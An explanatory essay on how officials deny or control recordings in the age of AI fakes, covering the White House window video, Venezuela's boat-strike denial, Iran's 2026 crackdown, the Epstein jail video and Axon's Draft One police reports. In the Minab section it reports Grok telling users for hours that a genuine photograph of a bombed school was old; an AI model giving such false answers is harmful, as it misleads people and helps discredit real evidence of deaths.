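# State surveillance, AI-generated media and official deniability

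## Recordings, fakes and the ways officials can deny them

Deniability is the ability of an official or agency to disown an act or a recording without anyone being able to show that they are lying. A small case from Washington has most of these elements. On 1 September 2025, a video spread on Instagram showing somebody tossing what looks like a black plastic bag out of a second-floor window of the White House. A White House official told *TIME* magazine that it was a contractor doing regular maintenance while President Donald Trump was away. Hours later, Trump told reporters that the video was "probably AI-generated", saying that the building's armoured windows do not open. *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* (Bennett, 2025) reported both statements. According to Newsday, Trump also said, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame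 AI," and the White House did not respond to a message about the discrepancy.

The bag itself mattered little, but an official can make the same denial when a video shows a beating or a bribe, and two developments have made such denials more serious. Governments record far more of public and private life than before, using street cameras, police body cameras, drones and phone intercepts, so they hold much of the evidence about what officials do. Meanwhile, synthetic media (images, audio or video that AI has made or materially altered) has become cheap and realistic. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a person gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake, a claim that works because everyone knows that fakes exist. *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* (Goldstein and Lohn, 2024) summarizes Chesney and Citron's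 argument.

### Who made the recording, and who holds the original

What an official can plausibly deny depends on who made a recording and who holds the original file, as the device first saved it.

When a bystander films an arrest and keeps the phone, the police can cast doubt on the clip but cannot make it disappear. If the police seize the phone, the state holds the recording. When an officer's body camera films the arrest, the police hold the only original, and outsiders see only what the police or a court decide to release. Surveillance and synthetic media together help officials most when an employee leaks a copy of official footage. The public then has a copy of uncertain origin, and the agency, which has the file that could confirm it, can call the copy a fake and decline to produce the original.

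### Three routes to deniability

Officials can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. In May 2025, the Associated Press filmed President Emmanuel Macron in an apparent altercation with his wife, Brigitte, as they left their plane in Hanoi. According to RTÉ's *In the age of AI, is doubt becoming a political strategy?*, the Élysée Palace first suggested that AI could have created the footage, which later proved real. Macron then said that the couple had been joking. Goldstein and Lohn point out that an aide or an anonymous supporter can claim that a recording is fake on an official's behalf, which limits the damage to the official's reputation if somebody disproves the claim.

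An official can also issue a fabricated or altered image and disclaim it when caught. In January 2026 the White House answered criticism of an altered image by promising that "the memes will continue", according to the Associated Press report *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Fortune, 2026). David Rand of Cornell University told the agency that the word "meme" looked like an attempt to pass the image off as a joke. In a milder case in the Philippines in 2025, allies of Vice President Sara Duterte shared a video of two AI-generated schoolboys criticising the impeachment case against her. The presidential palace's press officer accused the politicians of spreading disinformation. One reply, quoted in the headline of a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, was "Even if it's AI…I agree with the point". A politician who says this can no longer use the video as evidence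 but still benefits from any persuasion it has already done.

An official can withhold, cut or discard footage that only the state holds, without using AI or lying about any particular file. In 2005 the US Central Intelligence Agency destroyed 92 videotapes of its interrogations of two detainees. Michael Hayden, the agency's director when the destruction became public in 2007, said the tapes could have exposed its officers' identities. Cutting footage is subtler than destroying it. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) class selective edits and deceptive narration of real footage as "contextual distortion", alongside face swaps and invented events in their scheme of deceptive media.

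### The vocabulary of proof

Suppose a passer-by films an arrest on a phone and sends the clip to a newspaper. The clip's *provenance* is its documented history, from the device that made it to the copy in hand. Its *chain of custody* is the record of who held it as evidence, when, and what they did to it. *Authentication* means showing that a recording is what somebody says it is. It need not be technical, since the passer-by can testify to having filmed the arrest. An opposing lawyer may raise *synthetic doubt*, an objection that the clip may be AI-made, to get the court to discount, test or delay it.

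A *hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing even one pixel changes the code. If the passer-by publishes the hash on the night of the arrest, anyone can compute the hash of the newspaper's copy a year later and check whether it is the same file. A *digital signature* is a code, made with a secret key, that shows whether a file has changed since it was signed and, unlike a hash, who vouched for it. Some cameras can sign a picture as they take it, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for attaching signed provenance records to media.

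A *detector* is software that estimates how likely a file is to be AI-made. In October 2026 a clip on X seemed to show the philanthropist Susan Dell dancing in a red dress, with a caption insisting that it was not AI. Lead Stories ran it through two detectors (*Fact Check*, 2026). One rated it 87.5% likely to be AI-generated and the other as much as 99%. The clip's provenance was stronger evidence, because it had appeared on Instagram twelve days earlier with AI disclaimers attached. A low score would have been weaker evidence than these high ones, because some fakes always get through. As Goldstein and Lohn note, a file is not proven authentic just because no detector flags it.

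### Three questions that people run together

People arguing over a recording often confuse whether the file is unaltered, whether it was genuine when made, and whether it shows what someone claims. Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two.

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since it was hashed, but not whether the events in it happened. Someone who makes an AI-generated video of a minister accepting cash can hash and sign it within a second of producing it, and every unaltered copy will match. If a messaging app compresses a real clip of an arrest, its hash will no longer match the original's, although everything in the picture happened. Even an unaltered copy of the real clip can carry a false claim if its caption gives the wrong city or leaves out what happened in the minute before.

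Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of image generators up to October 2026, observe that valid signed provenance credentials can document how a file was made but do not verify that the event it shows took place. They add that platforms can strip the credentials by re-encoding a file, and anyone can do so by taking a screen capture. A missing credential is therefore weak evidence that a file is fake.

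The White House window case shows how easily people can confuse whether a video is genuine with what it shows. The official explained what the video showed in his statement about a contractor, whereas Trump denied that it was genuine. If reporters had asked only whether the file had been edited, both men could have given the same answer.

With voice recordings, it is also easy to confuse whether two recordings have the same speaker with whether the speaker is human. Forensic voice examiners normally report a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits one person speaking in both recordings than two different people. A ratio above 1 favours the same speaker. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) gave a practising Czech examiner twenty recordings of public figures, some genuine and some wholly or partly cloned. They warned the examiner that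 the batch included clones and asked the examiner to treat each recording as normal casework. The four genuine recordings received ratios from 3.1 to 388. Of four full clones from the commercial service ElevenLabs, two received 32.7 and 14.9, within the genuine range, and the examiner flagged neither as synthetic. These scores were not wrong as voice comparisons, since a good clone resembles the person it copies, but a court that heard "strong support for the same speaker" could easily take it to mean that the person had said the words.

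### How good the fakes are in late 2026

Image generators can now produce plausible photographs, legible documents and the same face across many scenes. For example, Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and keeps five characters consistent from picture to picture, according to the review by Wu and colleagues. Several photographs that agreed with one another used to corroborate an event, but fakes made from the same reference photos would also agree.

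The two most useful studies of video are *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) and *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). *DF26* collected 271 real clips of one person speaking, as at a podium, in a studio or to a webcam, and used seven recent video generators to produce 2,420 counterparts. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged a sample of them as five-second muted clips. The second study took the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies and used nine generators to produce the footage that followed. It asked twenty reviewers to label each clip real, generated or uncertain. For voices, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) ran an online listening game in which 1,768 people judged English clips, half of them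 genuine and half from 138 speech systems.

| Study | What people judged | Fakes they caught | Genuine items they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | Muted clips of one speaker | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| Liang and colleagues | Clips of crisis events | 60.3% | 71.9% |
| Müller and Choong | Voice clips | 71.2% | 64.1% |

Detection rates varied widely between generators. Reviewers of the crisis clips caught only 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, a commercial generator. In the speaker test, the clips hardest to detect came from LTX 2.3, an open model that needed about three minutes on one data-centre chip to extend a real first frame into a short video. Viewers called those clips fake 25.2% of the time and genuine clips fake 24.0% of the time, so for practical purposes they could not tell the two apart.

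For an official who wants to disown a genuine recording, the last column matters more than the one before it. Depending on the study, between 24% and 36% of genuine items failed to convince people, even though no official had disputed them. Müller and Choong think this is getting worse. Listeners accepted 72.7% of genuine speech in a 2021 version of the same game and 64.1% in the new one, while their success with fakes barely changed. The comparison is imperfect because at least some of the genuine clips in the new game come from collections that did not exist in 2021, and the players were self-selected. Participants in all three studies also knew they were looking for fakes, which people scrolling through a news feed mostly are not, so the measured rates probably overstate everyday suspicion. They may be more realistic once somebody prominent has called a particular clip AI.

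Detectors do not reliably identify fakes either. A common measure is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. Nine recent detectors scored between 75.6% and 94.3% on an established set of face swaps and talking heads, but between 44.0% and 69.7% on the new speaker clips. Outdated training data explains much of the drop. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best of the nine on clips from one newer generator, it scored at least 93.1% on three of the four commercial generators but stayed near 70% on the fourth. Retraining it on a different generator's clips lowered its average. An investigator with a file of unknown origin cannot know which of these results applies to it.

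Ordinary sharing makes AI-generated video even harder to detect. Liang and colleagues re-encoded their clips, halved the resolution, cut the frame rate to eight per second and added an invented news badge, which is roughly what happens to a video as it passes from account to account. Five set-ups of AI models that other researchers had tuned to detect generated video caught 46.0% of the fakes before these changes and 1.4% afterwards, when they labelled nearly every clip real. Adding only the badge to re-encoded clips lowered the detection rate from 29.9% to 14.0%. A verdict of "real" on a widely shared clip is therefore very weak evidence, whether a newspaper is defending genuine footage or a ministry is defending its own fake.

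Voice detection has better reported results. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5% of the time, far more often than the listeners. But it was their own system, trained partly on internal data, and its accuracy fell to 83.7% on voices from one of the newest families of speech generators. Müller and Choong warn that such detectors generalise poorly to generators they were not exposed to in training. Unaided listening is no substitute, as *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) also concludes.

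Professional training doesn't clearly solve the problem either. Before the casework described above, Malinka and colleagues had two of the only three examiners who routinely do such work in the Czech Republic listen to sentences without their tools. The pair caught 94% of fully cloned English sentences from an older open-source system, but only 65% of those made with ElevenLabs in 2024. In Czech, their working language, the two made opposite errors. One accepted all sixteen genuine sentences but caught only four of the sixteen from ElevenLabs. The other caught all sixteen clones but also called eleven of the sixteen genuine sentences synthetic. Neither made any errors with high confidence, which is somewhat reassuring, provided that examiners' doubts are reported in court.

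## The view that fakes help officials disown genuine recordings

If trained examiners can mistake a real voice for a clone, an official caught on a genuine recording can plausibly claim it is fake. When Chesney and Citron published *Deep Fakes* (2019), their law review article on the liar's dividend, they had few such denials to study and argued mostly from imagined cases. They wrote that a liar could produce altered footage that contradicts the accusation. This is risky because somebody may expose the footage, though less so when the accuser has no press attention or technical help. A liar could also call the genuine recording a deep fake, their term for any highly realistic digital forgery. They expected the dividend from this simple denial to grow "in proportion to success in educating the public", because people taught to distrust video would accept the denial more easily.

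Human rights workers now have real cases to support this view. Sam Gregory heads WITNESS, an organisation that defends video and audio as human rights evidence. In 2021 he warned that authoritarian governments could use the mere existence of deepfakes to dismiss genuine phone footage of state violence, in Myanmar and elsewhere. His colleague Mahsa Alimardani, who has studied Iranian censorship for more than a decade, and Afsaneh Rigot, founder of the digital rights group the De|Center, have since set out the argument most fully in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026). They draw on examples from Iran, Gaza and Tigray, and blame several governments and several opposition movements.

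### How doubt becomes an advantage

Few people would dispute the argument's starting premise that once everyone knows a convincing video costs almost nothing to make, a video alone no longer proves that an event took place. People can then doubt even a genuine video without finding anything wrong with it. Alimardani and Rigot call this condition "ambient uncertainty", a phrase they borrow from shirin anlen of WITNESS.

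When a recording is in doubt, careful editors wait while somebody traces the earliest copy, matches the buildings to a map and perhaps asks a forensic specialist. Chesney and Citron predicted that newsrooms would hold back real and disturbing footage for fear of being fooled. Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, a research programme on data integrity, described a case of this kind in Poynter (2026). When President Trump posted a photograph of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs, journalists hesitated over it because Trump had posted AI-altered images before, and *The New York Times* found detectors of little help.

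Finally, delay favours whoever already holds power. Chesney and Citron argue that when truth becomes a matter of opinion, "power flows to those whose opinions are most prominent". An official has a press office and often the original file, while the person who filmed the beating has a phone and may have good reason to hide. The official needs people to believe the denial only until a vote or funeral has passed, or until public attention moves on.

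Alimardani and Rigot argue that a denial need only create an "interval of doubt". They reason that people form their picture of an event in the first hours or days, and that a correction reaches them later, if at all. A denial therefore "only needs to make the truth arrive to its audience damaged", and doesn't have to win the argument.

The last step of the argument is also the most open to challenge. Delay helps the powerful only if someone makes a decision in the meantime, or if first impressions survive the correction. It is also not clear that the powerful benefit most. Alimardani has written that the liar's dividend "redounds to the regime more than anyone else", a line quoted in WITNESS's *The Silence Cannot Stand* (2026). Yet she and Rigot also say that generative AI has democratised denial, so that anyone with a social media account can do what once required control of a country's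 networks. Both claims may be true in Iran, but only the first is about officials.

### Two denials on 2 September 2025

Forensic evidence also conflicted with Trump's denial of the White House window video. Newsday reported the findings of Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, who examined the clip. He saw none of the watermarks that some AI generators insert. He found that the shadows, including the falling bag's, were physically consistent and that the flags moved as real flags do. Together with the earlier statement by Trump's staff about a contractor, these findings make Trump's version unlikely. His reason for doubt, that the windows don't open, had some support, since Michelle Obama had made the same complaint on television in 2015.

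Trump had blamed AI before. In 2023 the Lincoln Project, a group that opposes him, ran an advertisement, "Feeble", showing him stumbling over words. Trump posted that the group was using AI to make him look bad, and the group told the Associated Press that it had not used AI in the advertisement. The Star's *Fake news?* (2025), an Associated Press analysis, treats Trump's 2025 aside about blaming AI for something "really bad" as an endorsement of the tactic, though he may have been joking. In the same analysis Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, says that people caught on tape once "had to own it" and no longer do. In 2016 Trump did apologise within hours when the *Access Hollywood* tape caught him boasting about groping women. But as Goldstein and Lohn note, he reportedly suggested a year later, without blaming AI, that the tape was not authentic.

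On the same day in Caracas, Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, disputed a video that Trump himself had posted. It showed a strike on a speedboat in the Caribbean, and the Trump administration said the strike had targeted the Tren de Aragua gang and killed eleven people. Ñáñez said the video was very likely made with AI. His government cited a cartoon-like explosion, stylised water, visual artefacts, the word "UNCLASSIFIED" on the picture and an unknown watermark (MercoPress, 2025). He also accused the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, of deceiving Trump with an AI video, and asked for an assessment of it from Google's chatbot Gemini.

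Reuters ran the video through a manipulation detector and found no sign of tampering, but described the check as preliminary, according to its report on the site of the monitoring group Airwars. Daren Dhoray, a cybersecurity specialist, told a Trinidadian newspaper group that a firm verdict would be hard to reach without the original, because somebody could pass a real video through an AI tool and a detector would then flag it. The better evidence came from relatives and friends, who confirmed the dead men's identities, as Guardian Media's *Relatives, friends confirm identities of Venezuelan men killed in US strike* reported.

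The strike happened, so the claim that AI had invented it was wrong. Whether Ñáñez was lying is harder to say. An official who repeats a chatbot's answer may believe it, and can blame the chatbot if the answer turns out to be false, and so has deniability. But the denial did little for Venezuela's own case. The Pentagon had released no details of how it carried out the strike or what drugs the boat carried, yet Ñáñez disputed the explosion, which other people could confirm.

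### Iran, January 2026

The Iranian government could do much more than issue a statement. In *Iran's internet blackout as media event*, Almasi (2026) dates the unrest to strikes in Tehran's Grand Bazaar on 27 December 2025, which grew into demonstrations across more than thirty provinces. On 8 January the authorities shut down the internet almost completely. Amnesty International found from verified videos and eyewitness accounts that security forces in the streets and on rooftops fired rifles and pellet-loaded shotguns at protesters, killing thousands, mainly on 8 and 9 January. Alimardani says that reports from Tehran in the first days of the blackout focused on the deaths of security officers and described the crowds as rioters and terrorists.

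Surveillance on the ground reduced the evidence before anyone could dispute it. At checkpoints, guards searched people's phones and detained those with protest footage, according to Alimardani and Rigot. Contacts in Shiraz sent WITNESS photographs of blood on a pavement. The photographs showed only the ground, because the photographers risked being seen if they raised their phones any higher. Fact-checkers can hardly locate a picture of a pavement with no building in it. By frightening witnesses, the searches therefore also made the surviving pictures easier to deny.

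WITNESS reports that officials then called protest videos, chants and images "AI made". They could point to real signs of AI, some of which the protesters' sympathisers had added. On 28 December somebody filmed a man sitting down in front of armed security men on motorcycles, and a screenshot spread around the world as Tehran's version of the Tank Man of Tiananmen Square. The original was a blurry, zoomed-in shot from a tall building. Somebody ran the still through a generative AI editing tool, which merged two of the security men into one. The Israeli state's Persian-language account shared the edited version, and people then dismissed the whole scene as an Israeli conspiracy. Alimardani told this story in *An Internet Blackout Hides A Regime's Excesses*, an episode of the radio programme On the Media.

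Alimardani also described a case from two days later, in which an account claiming to belong to the Mojahedin-e-Khalq, an exiled opposition group, accused others of dubbing chants supporting the former monarchy over protest footage. When she looked for the dubbed version, the earliest copy she found came from the same account. She concludes that whoever ran it made both the fake and the accusation, to persuade people that genuine monarchist chants were fake too. She also thinks the state was behind the account, but she infers this from state operators' record of posing as exiles.

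A widely shared picture of hundreds of bodies in a Tehran morgue turned out to be AI-generated, and government supporters used it to cast doubt on a real photograph from the same morgue, at Kahrizak. France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026) describes how its reporters responded by authenticating several videos from Kahrizak, some filmed in the same courtyard as the photograph. Separately, a fact-checking network of European public broadcasters verified three clips from the morgue in which at least 40 bodies are visible, according to EBU Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* (2026).

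The government's critics kept producing such material. On 9 April 2026 Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator, posted a picture of blood-soaked Tehran streets as a record of the January killings. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking unit, flagged it within hours, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*. An uncropped version had nonsensical shop signs. In *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online*, Full Fact judged that AI had very probably made the picture, but said the authorities really had killed thousands. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the exposed fake gave the government grounds to call all records of January suspect. That is plausible, but they do not cite an official who used this picture that way.

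Some accusations of fakery were correct. DW reported that AI-manipulated pictures from an Iranian agency, SalamPix, passed through a French agency into the databases of several others, and from there to *Der Spiegel* and the Dutch broadcaster RTL. Many agencies then blocked SalamPix or issued warnings. Iranians who heard that Western newsrooms had published fake pictures of the protests could reasonably have wondered whether other pictures were fake too.

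The government also had an argument that did not depend on AI. By 29 January the Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) had verified 6,479 deaths, while medical workers and a health ministry official put the toll above 30,000. Alimardani says the government treats the gap as proof that all the figures are lies. HRANA says it can't reach every case, and some families are too frightened to let anyone record a child's name.

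### The graves at Minab

In the war that began on 28 February 2026, opponents of the Iranian government made the same accusation against its genuine evidence. On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities said it killed about 170 people, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Nobody claimed responsibility in the first days. Alimardani and Rigot, writing in July, attribute the strike to the United States and say that, as the bombing began, the United States and Israel denied causing civilian casualties.

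On 2 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted a genuine photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some accounts in the Iranian diaspora opposition called it AI-generated. In India, a lawyer and influencer who supports the ruling party said it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic, and his post drew more than 600,000 views. Alt News' *Mass burial of students in Iran* (2026) traced the picture to Araghchi's post, found that Reuters had distributed it with a credit to Iranian sources, and matched the site to the Minab cemetery on Google Maps. The match established where the graves were, but not who had fired on the school.

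Fakes circulated alongside the genuine evidence here too. Full Fact examined a picture, shared by the British MP Zarah Sultana, of parents bending over body bags. Several shrouds carried identical portraits, and the earliest account to post the picture said it had shared the AI image "symbolically". According to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*, the Iranian embassy in Austria posted a picture of a bloodstained schoolbag that Google's watermark detector identified as AI-made. The post weakened the Iranian government's evidence about deaths it was trying to publicise.

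AI tools also helped people dismiss real pictures. X users asked the site's chatbot, Grok, about a genuine photograph of the ruined school, and for hours it replied that the picture was old. After a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March, a self-described visual effects artist posted "heatmaps" and chatbot answers as proof that a photojournalist's pictures were fake. To most readers, a coloured heatmap looks like a forensic result, whatever produced it. *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, published by Tech Policy Press, found that the heatmaps and chatbot answers spread quickly as evidence, although *The Guardian* and *The Telegraph* had published the photographs as authentic.

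The Minab case does not fit well with the idea that denial serves the state against its critics. The accusers were private people, and the state they accused had published real evidence. But their doubts did help the governments that had been bombing Iran, which did not have to say anything about the photograph. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the burden fell on the bereaved, who had to prove that their children were dead. Some of the false claims about Minab did not need AI. The influencer's Indonesia story was a false caption. Monarchist accounts also miscaptioned a picture, offering it as proof that a misfired Iranian rocket had hit the school. New Lines Magazine's *The Bombing of an Iranian School* explains that the picture came from a town some 800 miles away.

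### Did the denials work, or did people only try them?

Checks exposed all of these denials as false. Journalists noticed the contradiction over the White House window within hours. Relatives named the men on the boat. The BBC obtained 392 leaked photographs of people killed in the Iranian crackdown, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Shayan Sardarizadeh on Identifying the Victims of Iran’s Deadly Protest Crackdown* (2026), and its staff confirmed hundreds of deaths despite the blackout. HRANA has since compiled a 1,350-page record naming the dead.

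Courts have also been unreceptive to claims that genuine recordings are fake. In *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, Pfefferkorn (2025) reports several failed attempts to dismiss incriminating videos as deepfakes in the US states of Washington, Pennsylvania and California. Pfefferkorn, a former litigator now at Stanford, is less hopeful about politics, where a politician can tell much of the public what is real and many people do not much care whether a clip is genuine.

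Alimardani and Rigot could accept all of this, because they think a denial can cause harm even if it fails, which makes their view hard to test with cases. To support it, evidence would have to show that people who heard a denial still doubted the recording after the correction, or that someone made a decision before the correction that they would not otherwise have made. The closest evidence in their article is from June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran. They report that some Iranians thought the government was exaggerating the danger until they saw the destruction themselves. This is the kind of harm their view predicts, but they attribute the distrust to decades of official lying and do not measure how much AI added to it.

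The same difficulty applies to January. Iranian officials have escaped punishment for the killings, but they also had guns, courts, checkpoints and control of the network. Alimardani compares the killings with those of 1988, when the government killed between 2,800 and 5,000 political prisoners. She says little collective memory of them survives inside Iran because nobody could document or broadcast them. That happened without synthetic media, so it is better evidence for the effect of suppressing records than for the effect of calling them fake.

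The known cases may also understate how well denial works, because a false denial is only recognised as false when somebody disproves it. The rest look like exposed fakes or unresolved rumours. Chesney and Citron described the conditions that determine whether a false claim can be disproved. In 2018 somebody altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that she seemed to tear up the US Constitution. Fact-checkers could answer quickly because the real image was already in wide circulation and the national press was watching. A video of the White House meets those conditions, and so did the photograph of the Minab graves once Reuters had distributed it. The Shiraz photographs of blood on the ground do not, so an official who called one of them fake would run little risk of being disproved.

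## The view that control of the recordings matters most

Civil-liberties groups see agencies' control of recordings as a larger source of deniability than AI. An agency that owns the camera, the archive and the editing software rarely needs to call a recording fake, because it can release the part that suits it and withhold the rest. Outsiders cannot check unreleased footage the way they could check the White House window video, which was already on Instagram.

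### More recording, in fewer hands

Axon is the largest provider of police body cameras in the United States, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) says Axon also dominates the market for storing police recordings online. In its release notes for July 2026, Axon announced a single page where administrators can see the audit records for street cameras, number-plate readers, stored evidence and case files. The page should help supervisors trace misuse, and it illustrates how many kinds of recording a department can now keep with one supplier.

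Police also get more use out of each recording. When an officer stops filming, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can use Draft One, Axon's report-writing tool, to turn the transcript into a police report. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida produced more than 3,000 reports with it between December 2024 and March 2025, according to records that EFF obtained.

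Phone intercepts are harder for outsiders to check than camera footage, because the people speaking usually don't know a recording exists. The public hears one only if the state uses it or somebody leaks it, as happened with a call Sheikh Hasina made as prime minister of Bangladesh.

More recording does not necessarily help officials, because a camera on every officer makes it harder to deny a beating when the footage comes out. The civil-liberties argument is about what happens before then, when the agency decides what to release and when.

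### Releasing some of it

The US government's records on Jeffrey Epstein are the best-documented recent example. Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, died in a federal jail in Manhattan in August 2019 while awaiting trial on sex-trafficking charges, and the city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. In July 2025 the Justice Department and the FBI published a memo on their review of the files. The agencies held more than 300 gigabytes of material and concluded that "no further disclosure would be appropriate or warranted".

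The memo gave substantial reasons for withholding the files. They included images of child sexual abuse and details that could identify some of the more than one thousand victims, and courts had sealed much of the material. But Congress then passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which required the department to publish its records, and the department released millions of documents. Some of them explained a mistake that the department had made in public that same July, as described below. The memo's reasons therefore justified withholding some of the files, but the department had used them to withhold nearly everything.

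The argument continued after the law passed. In December 2025 at least 16 files, including a photograph showing President Trump, disappeared from the department's public page less than a day after it posted them (Sisak and Caruso, Associated Press, 2025). The department did not explain the removals at first, but the next day it restored the photograph and said prosecutors had wanted to check whether it showed any victims. The department maintains that it has released every document the law requires, but CBS News' *What's missing from the Epstein files?* (2026) identified numerous gaps. In October 2026 CBS News reported that missing pages and a reference to classified documents contradicted the department's account.

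People noticed the 16 files because they had already been public for a day. If an agency never posts a file, outsiders are unlikely to know it exists unless a released document mentions it. Outsiders also can't easily tell a proper redaction from a self-serving one, since both look like a black box on a page. Selective release therefore protects officials better than a claim of AI fakery, because officials who leave a file out make no claim that someone could disprove.

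### The missing minute

With the July memo, the department published what it called the "full raw" surveillance video from the night Epstein died, along with an enhanced copy. CBS News showed the footage to forensic video analysts, who doubted that it was raw. A visible mouse cursor and on-screen menu suggested that somebody had recorded a screen playing the footage. The file's metadata gave a creation date of 23 May 2025, almost six years after the death. Just before midnight, the clock in the picture jumped forward by a minute and the picture changed shape slightly. *Wired* had already worked out from the metadata that somebody had trimmed nearly three minutes from one of two source clips.

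Pam Bondi, then attorney general, said on 8 July that the jail's old recording system reset every night and lost the same minute each time. The Bureau of Prisons backed this explanation. On 2 September the House Oversight Committee released more than 33,000 pages of Epstein records it had subpoenaed from the Justice Department, along with a longer version of the video that included the missing minute. CBS News' *What the "missing minute" in the Jeffrey Epstein jail video shows* reports that a man, probably a jail employee finishing his shift, walks away from the guard desk during that minute, and nothing else of note happens.

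CBS News' *Mystery of the missing minute from Epstein jail video solved* found in internal FBI documents, published in early 2026, that an agent had obtained permission in June 2024, under President Biden, to destroy the master recording, which the bureau kept in a Bronx warehouse. The reason was administrative, since FBI policy does not let agents close a case file while an evidence item remains in storage. The FBI no longer had its master copy in May 2025, when its deputy director under President Trump, Dan Bongino, promised to release the original "so you don't think there are any shenanigans".

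An agent played another copy of the footage on the jail's recording system and captured the screen. The copy was in two files, and 62 seconds between them could not be captured. A specialist joined the clips in Adobe Premiere, a commercial video editor, trimmed some "padding" from the end of one and corrected the picture's shape. A video specialist had been unable to test the theory that a nightly reset caused the gap. The trimmed clip was the one that stopped just before 11:59 p.m., so, as *Wired* pointed out, the two clips should have overlapped. The trimmed part may have held the missing minute, or it may have been only a frozen screen.

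These documents do not point to a cover-up. Someone editing the footage to hide a murder would probably have noticed that the cursor was visible in the picture. But the episode, which did not require AI, does support the civil-liberties view in one respect. Bondi gave the public a wrong explanation, and nobody has shown that she lied, because a technician had apparently suggested it first. Until Congress obtained the longer version, outsiders could show that the video had been edited but not what was missing.

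The case fits less well with the idea that control benefits whoever has it. The department spent months defending a gap that concealed nothing, and the FBI had destroyed the master recording, which would have been the best answer to its critics. The version from Congress cannot fully replace the master. It has no metadata, a much lower resolution and four frames a second instead of about thirty, so analysts cannot confirm that it is a direct export. By contrast, when the CIA destroyed its interrogation tapes, it got rid of images that could have harmed its officers.

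The gap also drew attention away from the more serious problem of what the camera could see. In the memo, the department repeated the inspector general's finding that the footage would have captured anyone entering Epstein's tier from the common area. CBS News compared the video with diagrams of the unit and found the staircase to the tier almost entirely out of frame. Jim Stafford, a video forensics expert, called the official claim false, and four other experts agreed. The inspector general's office said the analysis did not change its conclusions, and CBS News stressed that it had not refuted the finding of suicide. Even a perfect, signed original would not have settled this dispute, which is over what the recording shows.

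Local cases get much less scrutiny. In October 2026 the Drudge Retort, a news-sharing site, reposted a NewsNation report under the title *Jail Videos Missing in Missouri Death Case*. Court filings accuse the Pike County Sheriff's Office of failing to turn over key footage from the last hour of Hollie Grote's life, and her family's lawyer says two important videos are gone. These are one side's allegations, but if the footage is gone, the family has no second copy to request, and Congress rarely issues subpoenas over local lawsuits.

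### Police reports with no clear author

The ACLU points out that police reports are often the only official account of an incident, which is why they matter to this argument. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association said in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

Draft One uses a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT to write a first-person narrative from a transcript of body camera audio, without using the video. The officer fills in bracketed gaps, edits the text, signs a statement that the report is accurate and pastes it into the department's records. EFF found in a July 2025 investigation that the original draft then disappeared, along with any record of which sentences the software had written. An officer whose testimony contradicted the report could say that "the AI wrote that", and EFF argues that the design makes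 this excuse hard to disprove.

Axon had chosen this design. At a recorded discussion, its senior product manager for generative AI said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors. Another Axon manager compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every draft typed on one. The comparison fails because one person writes all the drafts on a word processor, whereas both the officer and the AI contribute to a Draft One report, and a court may need to know which of them introduced a false sentence.

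The vendor also sometimes knew more than the police about which reports were written with AI. When a reporter asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their AI-written reports, the department struggled to find them. An Axon representative first said that there was no filter for finding them, then supplied a list from the company's own tracking. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. Some prosecutors would rather avoid the problem. The district attorney's office in King County, Washington, refuses any police narrative produced with AI.

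California changed the rules in October 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires a police report written with AI to name the program and include the officer's signature vouching for the facts. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the tool and on what footage. Utah already required a disclaimer and a certificate of accuracy. EFF predicted that California departments would have to save the drafts themselves, get Axon to change the product, or stop using it.

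Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a new setting, announced for December 2025, that keeps the original draft. It is off by default, which Axon says avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. Administrators can also now run a report on Draft One use across a whole department, which partly answers EFF's complaint that lists of such use did not exist.

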